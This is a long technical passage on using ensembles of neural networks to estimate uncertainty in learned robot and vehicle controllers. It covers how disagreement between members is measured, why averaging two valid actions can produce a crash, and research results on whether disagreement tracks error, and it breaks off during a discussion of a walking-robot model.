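At 20 m/s the ensemble predicts a drift of 2 m. The members' variances average 0.2 m². Their means differ from 2 m by −1, −1, 0, 0 and 2 m, and the average of the squares is 6/5, or 1.2 m². The total variance is 1.4 m², and disagreement between members accounts for 86% of it. If the mixture is treated as a bell curve, its 90% interval runs from about 0 to 4 m. That interval would include a true drift of 3.5 m, which the intervals of members 1 to 4 would miss. A true drift of 6 m would fall outside the ensemble's interval and those of all five members.

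Some engineers train the networks with squared error, without a variance output, and estimate uncertainty only from the spread of their predictions. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried this on 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, it gave worse uncertainty estimates than networks that had learned a variance. This is unsurprising because the spread of the predictions leaves out the noise in the data.

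### Choices between actions

For a policy that chooses between discrete actions, mutual information takes the place of the variance of the means:

I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ)

Here pₘ is member m's set of action probabilities, p̄ is the average of these sets, and H is entropy. The formula measures how much more spread out the averaged probabilities are than a typical member's. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, describes it as a standard measure for detecting unfamiliar inputs and choosing which data to collect next.

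Mutual information, I, avoids the false alarm that entropy gives when a drone can pass a tree on either side. If all five members give "left" and "right" 50% each, their average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, but so does each member's prediction, so I is zero. In a snowstorm, suppose three members give "left" 99% and two give "right" 99%. The average probability of "left" is then 59.8%, which has an entropy of 0.97 bits, while each member's entropy is only 0.08 bits. I is therefore 0.89 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two actions. But if all five members give "left" 99%, I is zero even if their confidence is unjustified.

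This score, I, depends on the ensemble as well as the situation. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that I cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of actions or the number of members, whichever is smaller. Two members therefore cannot produce more than 1 bit of disagreement, even with a hundred actions. Very confident members also push the score down. If four members are certain of "left" and the fifth gives "right" a 10% probability, I is 0.05 bits, less than the members' average entropy of 0.09 bits.

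Large networks tend to be more confident than small ones. Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers with between 4 and 41 million parameters, and the share of total uncertainty that came from disagreement fell to about 20% for the largest. The largest classifiers were also better at detecting unfamiliar images, so their disagreement scores, though lower overall, still tended to be higher for unfamiliar images. Because the scores vary with network size, an alarm threshold set for one ensemble may be useless for another.

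Variance can also miss disagreement, because it compares only the members' means. Suppose one dynamics model predicts that a gust will push the drone 1 m left or 1 m right with equal probability, and another predicts a bell curve centred on no drift. Both means are zero, so their variance is zero, even though the predictions are quite different. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) makes this point and recommends mutual information, which depends on the whole shape of each prediction.

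### What averaging removes

Averaging reduces error when the members' errors partly cancel. To calculate the reduction, we split member m's error into two parts, b + uₘ. The bias b is the average error over many repeated training runs, each with fresh data and fresh random weights. The remainder uₘ varies between training runs, with mean zero and variance σ² (the variance of the errors, not the variance that a network outputs). The correlation between any two members' remainders is ρ.

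The average of the members' outputs has the error b + (1/M) Σ uₘ. Squaring it gives M terms of the form uₘ², each worth σ² on average, and M(M − 1) products of different members' remainders, each worth ρσ². So

expected squared error = b² + [Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ²] / M² = b² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / M

*A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) derives the same result. Only the last term shrinks as the ensemble grows. The table gives values for b = 0 and σ² = 1.

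| | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error of one member | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squared error of the average of five | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Squared error with unlimited members | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Disagreement among five | 0.16 | 0.64 |

The benefit of adding members shrinks quickly. *Diversification Across Predictors* (2026), which applies the formula to predicting investment returns, gives the reduction in squared error from adding one member to an ensemble of M as (1 − ρ)σ² / [M(M + 1)]. At ρ = 0.8, a sixth member would lower the squared error by less than 0.01σ².

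Averaging cannot remove an error that all members share. If every member extends a drag curve in the same straight line, the average follows that line too. With ρ = 0.8, increasing b from 0 to 2 raises the squared error of the average of five from 0.84 to 4.84, but the disagreement stays at 0.16.

The last row of the table follows from an identity that Krogh and Vedelsby proved in 1994. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) explains that the squared error of the ensemble's average equals its members' average squared error minus their disagreement. The ensemble's average is therefore never worse than its members are on average, as long as squared error is the right measure of harm.

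The same identity shows why the two uses of an ensemble can conflict. In the table, the ensemble with four times as much disagreement has less than half the error. When the members are equally accurate, more disagreement means that averaging has cancelled more error. Higher disagreement can indicate higher error only if the members' own errors grow in unfamiliar conditions. Suppose σ² rises from 1 to 10 in a storm while ρ stays at 0.8. The disagreement rises from 0.16 to 1.6, and the squared error of the average rises from 0.84 to 8.4. Disagreement is then correctly higher in the storm, but it is less than a fifth of the squared error in both conditions.

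### Policies, value functions and dynamics models

The formulas apply to any set of numbers, but their meaning depends on what the members output.

When the ensemble members are policies, their individual variances describe variation in the training actions. Huang, Wu and Lv (2021), in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning with Imitative Expert Priors for Autonomous Driving*, trained an ensemble to copy a human driver and applied the mixture formulas to its actions. The average of the members' variances represents how much a driver's actions might vary in the same situation, and the variance of their means represents uncertainty from missing demonstrations. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) uses an ensemble to control a surgical robot. Each member outputs a sequence of movements, and the robot carries out the average sequence and uses the spread to detect unfamiliar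 scenes.

Value functions are more likely to share errors, because they often learn from each other's estimates or from a common one. Huang, Wu and Lv also trained two value networks with the same target, which included a third network's estimate. Any error in that estimate passes into both networks without making them disagree. Members can also disagree about values but favour the same action. If one member estimates 10 for left and 8 for right, and another estimates 20 and 18, their estimates differ by 10 points but both favour left.

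A dynamics model's output is easier to check than a value or an action because the next state arrives a moment later. A value may take the rest of the flight to verify, and an action has no correct answer to compare with unless an expert supplies one. A planner can also compute the ensemble's disagreement for each candidate action before choosing one. In *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2023) did this for simulated and real vehicles, with members that differed only in their initial weights. They measured disagreement as the entropy of the mixture of the members' predictions minus the members' average entropy, using a form of entropy that is quick to compute. Drawing one prediction from each member and taking the variance would have been simpler, but it would have mixed missing knowledge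 with noise. *EUBRL* (2025) treats next-state predictions similarly and extends the idea to reward predictions.

### Why the average action can be the worst one

Suppose an obstacle blocks every direction within 10 degrees of straight ahead. Two of an ensemble's four policies steer 20 degrees left and two steer 20 degrees right. Either turn would avoid the obstacle, but their average is straight ahead, which hits it. With five policies split three to two, the average is 4 degrees to one side, which also hits it.

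This is consistent with the guarantee that an average is no worse than a typical member, because the guarantee concerns squared error, which is the wrong measure of harm when two separate answers are right. If the demonstration went left, the squared errors of the four policies are 0, 0, 1,600 and 1,600, with an average of 800. The averaged action has a squared error of only 400, even though it is the only one of the five actions that ends in a crash.

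Disagreement can wrongly suggest uncertainty when more than one action is valid, as when a drone can pass a tree on either side. *Making two action heads agree* (2026) describes the same problem in a robot policy that outputs each movement in two equivalent forms. The two outputs can differ widely because each follows a different valid route.

The networks in an ensemble can also agree on a wrong action. *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) describes a test in which a robot had to push a block past an obstacle, with 100 demonstrations split equally between going left and going right. A network trained with squared error learned the average of the two and pushed the block straight ahead. Five such networks would probably all do the same, so the ensemble would show little disagreement even though the block would hit the obstacle.

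A controller can choose one member's action instead of averaging them all. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) compared the two options for a robot that generates several candidate actions and scores them for consistency. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate consistently succeeded more often than taking a weighted average. One reason was that candidates often represented different plans, such as approaching an object from different directions. Another was that some robot actions, such as headings, cannot sensibly be averaged as plain numbers. Headings of 179 and −179 degrees are almost the same, but their average is zero, which points the opposite way.

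If the controller chooses one member's action instead of averaging, the members' errors no longer cancel. It also has to keep to its choice, because switching members at every update could make it alternate between left and right until it reached the obstacle. Averaging is safer when all the good actions are similar, as when a hovering drone corrects a small drift.

Policies that generate a range of actions only partly avoid the problem. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) proves that a policy that smoothly turns random noise into actions cannot cover both "left" and "right" without sometimes producing an unsafe action in between. One member of an ensemble of such policies could therefore head for the obstacle even before any averaging.

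### Where the differences come from

Different starting weights are usually enough to make networks differ, because training can end in many solutions that fit the data about equally well. Another method, the bootstrap, gives each member its own training set by drawing N examples at random, with repeats, from the original N. On average, such a set contains about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that the bootstrap made their results worse, since each network learned from fewer distinct examples.

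Some controllers still combine the two methods. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) trained five driving policies from different starting weights and different bootstrap samples. Each policy trained for 2,000 passes through its data so that the five would fit the demonstrations closely but extrapolate differently. This choice makes sense when the aim is useful disagreement rather than the best average.

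Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, split the mutual information into a part due to random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of examples, and a part due to reweighting the training data. For each of four image and text datasets, they created many reweighted versions of the training data and trained several networks on each version from different seeds. The reweighting part was 11% as large as the seed part on a standard set of 50,000 small photographs, and 66% as large on a set of 900 images of skin lesions. The ratios for the other two datasets fell in between.

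Reweighting changes the importance of examples already in the dataset, so it cannot represent the effect of flights at 20 m/s that nobody recorded. A larger ensemble would average out differences between seeds but would contain no more information about those flights. Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles capture most epistemic uncertainty, and suggest that a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than extra data would, but this does not follow for unfamiliar conditions.

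Members can also differ in architecture. In a test on artificial data, *Diversification Across Predictors* compared ensembles of one model type with an ensemble that mixed linear models, ReLU networks and tanh networks. The mixed ensemble's members had less correlated errors, and averaging reduced its error more. Mixing should be especially useful far from the training data, where the predictions of ReLU networks continue in straight lines and those of tanh networks level off.

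To save computation, some designers let the members share their early layers and give each member its own final layers. This limits what the members can disagree about, because the final layers cannot recover information that the shared layers have discarded. If the shared layers turn a snowstorm and a grey wall into the same internal signals, each member gives the same output for both, so the amount of disagreement is also the same.

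A more diverse ensemble is not always more accurate. Wood and colleagues compared ensembles of small and larger networks on images of handwritten digits. The small networks disagreed more, but the ensemble of larger networks made smaller errors because its members were individually more accurate.

### The cost of M models

A standard ensemble of M networks takes M times as much training, storage and inference computation as one network. A controller that updates a hundred times a second has ten milliseconds to run all M networks and finish the rest of each update. The networks can run in parallel, but a small drone may lack the hardware to do this.

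Several methods imitate an ensemble with less computation. Monte Carlo dropout trains one network and switches off random units on each run, so repeated runs give different outputs. The Laplace approximation uses the curvature of the training loss to estimate how far the weights could change without spoiling the fit, then samples weights from that range. SWAG samples weights from a bell curve fitted to those the network had during training. BatchEnsemble and Masksembles train members that share most of their weights. Epinet adds an input, and different values of that input give different versions of the output.

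*Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) builds the ensemble's members from a single trained network. For each member, it randomly changes the weights of a hidden layer, then refits the next layer by least squares so that the refitted layer's outputs on a sample of familiar data stay as close as possible to the original ones. On inputs like those in the sample, the refit cancels most of the effect of the random change. On other inputs it may not, and the members' outputs then differ.

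Quint tested six methods on dynamics models for 11 simulated robot tasks. The models learned from the movements of expert controllers, and the unfamiliar data came from random actions. The table gives each method's average rank (1 is best) for telling unfamiliar data from familiar data, measured by AUROC.

| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Perturb and Correct | 1.27 |
| Separately trained ensemble | 2.64 |
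| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.18 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.18 |
| SWAG | 4.64 |
| Subspace inference | 5.09 |

Subspace inference samples weights from a small set of directions, usually ones in which the weights moved during training. These tests used total variance as the score, so the ranks do not measure the effect of disagreement alone. In a separate set of runs, the AUROC was 0.98 or higher on three robots but 0.343 on a simulated humanoid, where random actions usually received lower uncertainty scores than familiar ones.

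On the three tasks that Quint timed, building 50 members this way was 47 to 62 times faster than training 50 networks, and added less than two seconds to the time needed to train the first. Running the ensemble is no faster, because a controller must still evaluate every member.

Perturb and Correct also provides only one of an ensemble's two benefits, an estimate of uncertainty. It does little to reduce error because the refit makes each member match the original network rather than the correct answers. The members therefore share the original network's errors on familiar data, and averaging their predictions cancels little of that error. In Quint's test on small photographs, an ensemble of five separately trained networks classified 96.6% correctly, compared with 95.6% for Perturb and Correct, but Perturb and Correct was slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images.

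### The argument for ensembles

The case for using an ensemble to make a controller safer in unfamiliar conditions depends on four premises:

1. **Members disagree where data are missing.** Different starting weights make this possible but do not guarantee it, since networks with the same architecture and data may extrapolate in the same way.
2. **Disagreement tracks error.** Larger disagreement has to go with larger errors, and some uses also require it to match their size, although it leaves out every error that the members share.
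3. **The controller notices the disagreement in time.** The signal has to stand out from ordinary variation while the machine can still recover.
4. **Acting on it helps.** Averaging, caution or a switch to a fallback controller has to lead to a better result than the action the learned controller would otherwise have taken.

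## Whether ensemble members disagree where data are missing

Training pushes an ensemble's members towards the same outputs only where there are data. Elsewhere their outputs can differ, and in simple cases they do. It is much less certain whether they differ in large networks or at very extreme inputs.

### Many functions through the same points

Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, call a prediction underdetermined if many different predictions are equally consistent with the training data and the model's design. To illustrate, they trained 20 small networks on 200 noisy points from the curve y = sin 4x, with x between −1 and 0 or between 1 and 2, leaving a gap from 0 to 1. They then compared the networks' predictions for x from −3 to 4.

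The networks disagreed most below −1 and above 2, outside the range of the training data. They disagreed less between 0 and 1, although the training set has no points there either. A likely reason is that a smooth curve through the gap must fit data on both sides, while a curve beyond the range is constrained at only one end. For a drone trained in winds of 3 to 6 m/s and 9 to 12 m/s, we should therefore expect more disagreement at 20 m/s than at 7.5 m/s.

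Even if many suitable functions exist, training may not find them. In another experiment, Madras and colleagues trained a classifier to tell men from women using photographs in which all the men wore glasses and none of the women did, so a rule based on glasses fit the photographs as well as a rule based on faces. The classifier's error rate was 3% on similar photographs and 98% on photographs that broke the pattern, so it had almost always relied on the glasses. Five networks trained this way would probably agree on the wrong answer for the photographs that broke the pattern.

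For this test, Madras and colleagues estimated how much one network's prediction would vary under small weight changes that barely affect the training loss, rather than training a full ensemble. Across four tasks of this kind and two versions of the score, the AUROC for spotting photographs that broke the pattern ranged from 0.36 to 0.77.

### Agreement at the most extreme inputs

Ensemble members that have learned different functions can still produce nearly identical actions. Suppose five policies receive an input of size t, measured relative to a typical training input. Each policy multiplies t by its own slope (0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6) to get a raw score, then applies tanh to get a motor command between −1 and 1. The table gives the standard deviation across the five policies.

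| Input size t | Spread of raw scores | Spread of motor commands | Lowest of the five commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 0.0003 | 0.999 |

The raw scores spread out in proportion to t, but the commands converge once tanh flattens out. By t = 20, all five policies command full throttle. An alarm triggered when the commands' spread reaches 0.15 would go off at t = 2 but not at t = 5 or beyond, so it would flag a mildly unusual input but not an extreme one.

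The commands converge only because all five slopes have the same sign. If the lowest slope were −0.2 instead of 0.2, that policy would command full reverse at t = 20, and the spread would be 0.8. At extreme inputs, the spread therefore shows only whether the members disagree about direction.

This problem affects policies that squash or clip their commands and policies that choose between discrete actions. Under the conditions of Hein and colleagues' theorem, each member's probability for one action approaches 1 as the input grows, so if the members favour the same action, their disagreement vanishes. Ensembles of dynamics models or value functions with unbounded outputs keep the growing spread of the raw scores. A designer can also measure the disagreement between policies before the tanh is applied.

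Some designers divide the spread by the average output, so that one threshold suits outputs of different sizes. In the example, that ratio is 0.35 at every t, so it doesn't show that the input is becoming more extreme. The raw spread might also shrink if the outputs drift towards a constant, as Kang and colleagues observed, because members with the same training answers and loss would drift towards the same value.

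### What the spread measures in a simplified network

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, worked out what ensemble variance measures in random-feature models. These are simplified networks in which only the last layer learns:

h(x) = (1/√D) Σ θᵢ φ(ωᵢ, x)

Each of the D features φ(ωᵢ, x) could be a ReLU unit with fixed random weights ωᵢ, so that training adjusts only the θᵢ. If there are more features than training examples, many choices of θ fit every example exactly, and gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared θᵢ. The ensemble members train on the same data, but each draws its own random features, so they differ only by chance, much as in a standard ensemble of neural networks.

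Dern and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average of infinitely many such members equals the prediction of a single model with infinitely many features. This holds separately at every input x, familiar or not. If h∞(x) is that model's prediction, the variance of the members around their average is

Var[h(x)] = E[(h(x) − h∞(x))²]

The variance therefore measures how much we would expect a member's prediction to change if the member had unlimited features. It does not include the gap between the infinitely wide model's prediction, h∞(x), and the truth. If that model underestimates the drag on a drone in an unfamiliar wind, the members share the error and the variance does not reflect it.

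The variance can still reflect where data are missing. It is zero at every training example, because every member fits the examples exactly. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, it has a simple formula:

Var[h(x)] = r²(x) · ‖h∞‖² / (D − N − 1)

Here N is the number of training examples, and ‖h∞‖ measures the size of the function h∞ and does not depend on x. The factor r²(x) is the variance that a Gaussian process would give, a standard statistical model whose variance is larger where the data constrain the prediction less. In this special case, ranking inputs by the ensemble's variance gives exactly the same order as ranking them by the Gaussian process's variance, but the scale of the ensemble's variance depends on the size of the model. With the same 100 training examples, increasing D from 201 to 1,101 cuts the variance to a tenth.

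With more realistic features, such as ReLU units, the factor multiplying r²(x) can also depend on x, so the ranking can change. In a test with six training points and 200 ReLU features, the ensemble's variance differed substantially from the Gaussian process's across the input range. Dern and colleagues conclude that, in general, ensemble variance does not correspond to any conventional notion of uncertainty. This removes a theoretical guarantee that some engineers may have assumed, but disagreement may still rise away from the data, since the general formula still contains r²(x).

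The theorem does not cover networks that also learn their features, as ordinary neural networks do. Dern and colleagues checked part of the result on networks trained to predict house prices from 12,000 examples. An ensemble had about the same error as one larger network with the same total number of parameters. This supports the claim about averages but does not test the claim about variance. Evidence for that claim from trained networks comes mainly from image classifiers.

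### Disagreement among image classifiers

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) studied 13 ensembles of five image-classifying networks each. Ten ensembles were trained on small photographs and three on the larger ImageNet collection. The researchers tested them on images from the original datasets, new collections with the same categories, and digitally corrupted versions. The networks disagreed more on the unfamiliar images, as the first premise predicts.

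Abe and colleagues then compared images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain on average. The networks disagreed almost as much on familiar images as on unfamiliar ones, and the differences were at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant. Disagreement had risen because the individual networks had become less certain, so it added almost no information beyond their own probabilities.

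They also compared two ways of improving a small network: averaging its predictions with those of three others, or replacing it with one larger network. For each image they measured the improvement in the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. The two improvements correlated at 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on unfamiliar ones. On average, the gain from combining networks equals the disagreement between them, so disagreement was largely an estimate of what a larger network would gain. Dern and colleagues later proved a similar result for random-feature models.

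These results matter less for a controller that has no other measure of uncertainty. Abe and colleagues' classifiers output probabilities, which already provided most of the warning. A deterministic policy outputs an action without any measure of uncertainty, so ensemble disagreement could be the only warning available, even if it would be redundant in a classifier.

Disagreement among ensemble members can also be worse than a single network's uncertainty at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) trained five networks on 200 ImageNet categories and tested them on nine sets of unfamiliar images, including plants and animals, textures, medical photographs and random noise. The table gives the AUROC for telling the unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

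| Score | Average over nine sets | Plants and animals |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a single network | 0.860 | 0.896 |
| Disagreement (mutual information) | 0.835 | 0.820 |
| Average entropy of the five networks | 0.881 | 0.917 |
| Entropy of the averaged probabilities | 0.882 | 0.911 |

Disagreement did worse than a single network because mutual information is high only when the members are confident in different answers. If one member gives "left" 60% and another gives it 40%, the mutual information is only 0.03 bits, but if they give 99% and 1%, it is 0.92 bits. On most of the unfamiliar images, each network spread its probability over many categories, which limited how high the mutual information could be.

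The exception was a set of images that other researchers had selected because a similar network classified them confidently. Disagreement was the best of the entropy-based scores on this set. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the members could disagree more on these images because each member was more confident. This exception may be more relevant to a controller than the average result, since an ensemble is most useful when each member is overconfident.

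The average entropy of the ensemble's members detected unfamiliar images better than a single network's entropy did, even though it does not measure disagreement between members. Xia and Bouganis attribute this to averaging: each network's entropy detects unfamiliar images imperfectly, but the five networks' errors differ and partly cancel. An ensemble can therefore improve detection even if its members do not disagree more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

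### Less disagreement in larger models

In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024), ensemble members disagree less as each member becomes larger. Kirsch divided 24 separately trained image classifiers into groups, ranging from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve, and treated each group's averaged prediction as one member of a new ensemble. Larger groups disagreed less about images of house numbers, which were absent from the training data. Their disagreement was also a slightly less reliable way to tell these images from images like the training data.

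Averaging policies can hide their disagreement. Suppose two policies give "left" a probability of 99% and two give "right" 99%. Treated as four ensemble members, they have a mutual information of 0.92 bits. If each "left" policy is averaged with a "right" policy, both pairs give each side 50%, and the mutual information between the pairs is zero. Someone who sees only the pairs' outputs cannot detect the disagreement within each pair.

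Kirsch suggests that a large network may do something similar internally, because its wide layers average many signals. In an experiment with ensembles of ten digit classifiers, widening the networks reduced their disagreement on digits and on unfamiliar images of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch then extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide one by selecting different subsets of its weights. These disagreed almost as much as the members of a separately trained ensemble. Kirsch notes that this result is consistent with hidden averaging but does not prove it.

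Lower disagreement did not always make detection worse. In the digit experiment, the wider networks were slightly better at telling clothing from digits. Christensen and colleagues also found that larger classifiers disagreed less and had better detection. However, Kirsch cites Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), who found significantly worse detection for similar networks trained on small photographs. Engineers who replace the networks in an ensemble with larger ones should therefore check whether disagreement still ranks inputs correctly.

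### Results in favour of ensembles

The best-known evidence for ensembles comes from a comparison by Ovadia and colleagues (2019). Kirsch credits it with showing that ensembles outperform more complex approximations to Bayesian inference on many tasks. Abe and colleagues also accept that ensembles maintain accuracy and calibration on shifted data better than other methods, but they object that one larger network can provide the same benefits.

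Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give more direct evidence that separately trained networks behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. They trained five copies of one network on ImageNet from different random seeds, and all five had almost the same accuracy on familiar images, between 74.25% and 74.46%. They then tested how well each network's internal signals could be used to detect photographs of unfamiliar plants and animals. With a detector called RankFeat and a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted ranged from 46.58% to 84.70% across the five networks.

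Fang and colleagues explain this through the loss landscape, which describes how the loss changes with a network's weights. All the networks had weights that gave a low loss on familiar data, but the same weights could give a high or low loss on unfamiliar data. Tests on familiar data therefore cannot identify which network will perform best in new conditions.

Combining the internal signals of four networks reduced the average share of wrongly accepted images from 63.06% to 40.92%. With the simplest detector, which uses only the highest class probability, the share fell less, from 58.38% to 53.42%. Combining slightly altered copies of one network also helped less than combining separately trained networks.

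Fang and colleagues also compared three smaller networks with one larger network that had about as many parameters in total. The three did better with most detectors, but the larger network generally did better with a gradient-based detector. This qualifies Abe and colleagues' view that a larger network can replace an ensemble, though the larger network also had a different architecture.

The results for and against ensembles are mostly compatible. Fang and colleagues measured the benefit of combining the networks' signals and did not use disagreement as a score. Separately trained networks can respond differently to unfamiliar images, and averaging can make use of those differences even though the spread of the networks' output probabilities is a poor detector of such images.

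### A recent test with continuous outputs

Dynamics models and many policies output continuous quantities, so classifiers are an imperfect guide to them. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) tested an ensemble of five networks that predict air pressure and friction on a car's surface. The networks trained on 3,252 fastbacks, whose roofs slope continuously down to the tail. The test set contained 100 new fastbacks, 100 notchbacks (which have a separate boot) and 100 estate cars (which have a more upright rear).

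| Test cars | AUROC of disagreement against fastbacks | Increase in pressure error | Increase in pressure disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notchbacks | 0.562 | 4% | 1% |
| Estates | 0.883 | 35% | 11% |

The disagreement hardly distinguished notchbacks from fastbacks. This was a minor failure, because the networks predicted pressure almost as accurately for notchbacks as for fastbacks, even though the notchback shape was new. The networks made larger errors on estates and disagreed more about them. The ensemble also detected estates better than Monte Carlo dropout (AUROC 0.650) and a method based on Gaussian processes (0.719).

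This is good evidence for the first premise, but it covers only one kind of change. The estates differed from the training cars in shape, while the airspeed and air density stayed the same, so the experiment does not test what happens when a variable goes far beyond its usual range.

### Adding a fixed random function

If ordinary training does not keep the members apart, a designer can build differences into them. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose giving each member a second network with random weights that never change. For a value function, member k's estimate is

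Qₖ(s, a) = fₖ(s, a) + β pₖ(s, a)

Training adjusts only fₖ. The fixed network pₖ is called the prior function, and the constant β sets its weight. To match the training data, fₖ must learn the correct value minus the weighted output of pₖ.

Suppose an action in a familiar state is worth 10 and β is 1. If the two members' prior functions output 3 and −2, training moves the adjustable networks towards 7 and 12, so both members estimate 10. In an unfamiliar state, the prior functions might output −4 and 5. If the adjustable networks still output 7 and 12, the estimates are 3 and 17. The members disagree because the adjustable networks have not been trained to offset the prior functions' outputs in that state.

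This works only if the adjustable networks do not learn to cancel the prior functions everywhere. If a prior function output 3 for every state, the adjustable network could learn to subtract 3 everywhere, and the prior function would create no disagreement. Osband and colleagues leave open which prior functions suit deep reinforcement learning.

Prior functions can also help with squashed commands, but only if they make the members disagree about the command's direction. In the five-slope example, the raw scores at t = 20 are 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12. If prior functions changed these scores to −12, −2, 8, 18 and 28, the spread after tanh would rise from 0.0003 to 0.97. Changing them to 3, 10, 17, 24 and 31 would leave all five commands close to 1.

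In *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020) tested the method on a simulated car crossing an intersection. Four times a second, the car chose whether to go, give way or follow one of up to four other vehicles. Ten networks with prior functions estimated the value of each choice. During training, the other vehicles' desired speeds were between 8 and 12 m/s.

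Hoel and colleagues measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the ten estimates divided by their mean. In familiar test episodes, this ratio was below 0.15 for 99% of the chosen actions, so they set the limit at 0.2. The car took the action with the highest average value among those below the limit. If no action qualified, it braked hard to give way.

With this rule, the car had no collisions in the familiar test episodes. When the other vehicles drove at fixed speeds of up to 20 m/s, the rule prevented most collisions. The car used emergency braking in more episodes as the speeds rose. In one example, a vehicle approached at 20 m/s, and the averaged estimates wrongly implied that the car could cross first. The ratio then exceeded the limit for every action, and the car stopped in time.

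The rule also flagged some rare situations within the training range. Hoel and colleagues explain that these situations contributed few training updates, so the adjustable networks had not learned to cancel their prior functions there. The method is meant to work this way, but the experiment does not show that the prior functions caused the result, because they compared their ensemble only with a single DQN. An ensemble without prior functions might have done equally well.

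Their uncertainty score also depends on the average estimate, because it divides the standard deviation by the mean. The reward was 1 for crossing and −1 for a collision, so the mean can be close to zero when the outcome is in doubt. If ten estimates have a standard deviation of 0.05 and a mean of 0.9, the ratio is 0.06, well below the limit. If the mean is 0.1 instead, the ratio is 0.5 and the rule rejects the action. Some of the emergency braking may therefore have been triggered by consistently low estimates, which indicate a risky crossing, rather than by disagreement about an unfamiliar speed.

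## Whether disagreement matches the size of a controller's errors

Ensemble members can disagree more in unfamiliar conditions but still by much less than the size of their errors. For example, their predictions might spread over ten centimetres when the ensemble's prediction is off by a metre. How much this matters depends on how the controller uses the disagreement.

### When order is enough and when size matters

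For some uses, disagreement only needs to rise and fall with the error. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) trained a dynamics model of a four-legged robot to predict up to 32 steps ahead, using each prediction as the input for the next. Training cut a sequence short once the disagreement among five members reached 0.081, the typical level two steps ahead after an initial phase of training. Compared with always predicting 32 steps, this needed 72% fewer prediction steps and lowered the typical error of 160-step forecasts from 0.429 to 0.389. The threshold is itself a level of disagreement, so it works even if disagreement does not match the size of the errors.

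If a planner sets its collision margin from an ensemble's disagreement, that disagreement needs to match the size of the errors. Suppose an ensemble gives a standard deviation of 0.1 m for a drone's sideways position, but the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The planner keeps the predicted path two of the ensemble's standard deviations, or 0.2 m, from a wall. If the errors follow a bell curve, the intended risk of hitting the wall is 2.3%. But 0.2 m is 0.4 of the true standard deviation, so the actual risk is 34%. Keeping the risk at 2.3% would require a margin of 1 m.

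The same mistake distorts choices between routes. The planner estimates a 0.13% risk for a shortcut that passes 0.3 m from the wall, so it chooses the shortcut over a long detour, but the real risk is 27%. Between two shortcuts with equal clearance, it would still choose the safer one, because making every interval five times too narrow doesn't change their order. Multiplying every interval by five would also fix the margins, if the factor were known and the same everywhere.

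### A test on a walking robot

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, built a learned simulator of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, in which policies could train without a physics simulator. It predicts the robot's next state from the previous 32 steps, then feeds that prediction back in to predict the state after that, making 50 predictions per second of walking. Each prediction is made by an ensemble of five members. Li and colleagues write that the members' disagreement "closely follows the trend of the prediction error", and support this with a graph but no correlation coefficient.

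Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested this claim on the released model, using the ten 20-second recorded walks released with the code. Singh cut these into 20 separate stretches of 400 steps and measured ranking with Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of two sets of numbers, not their sizes. It is 1 if the orders match exactly and around 0 if they are unrelated. Over the first 100 forecast steps, the correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90.

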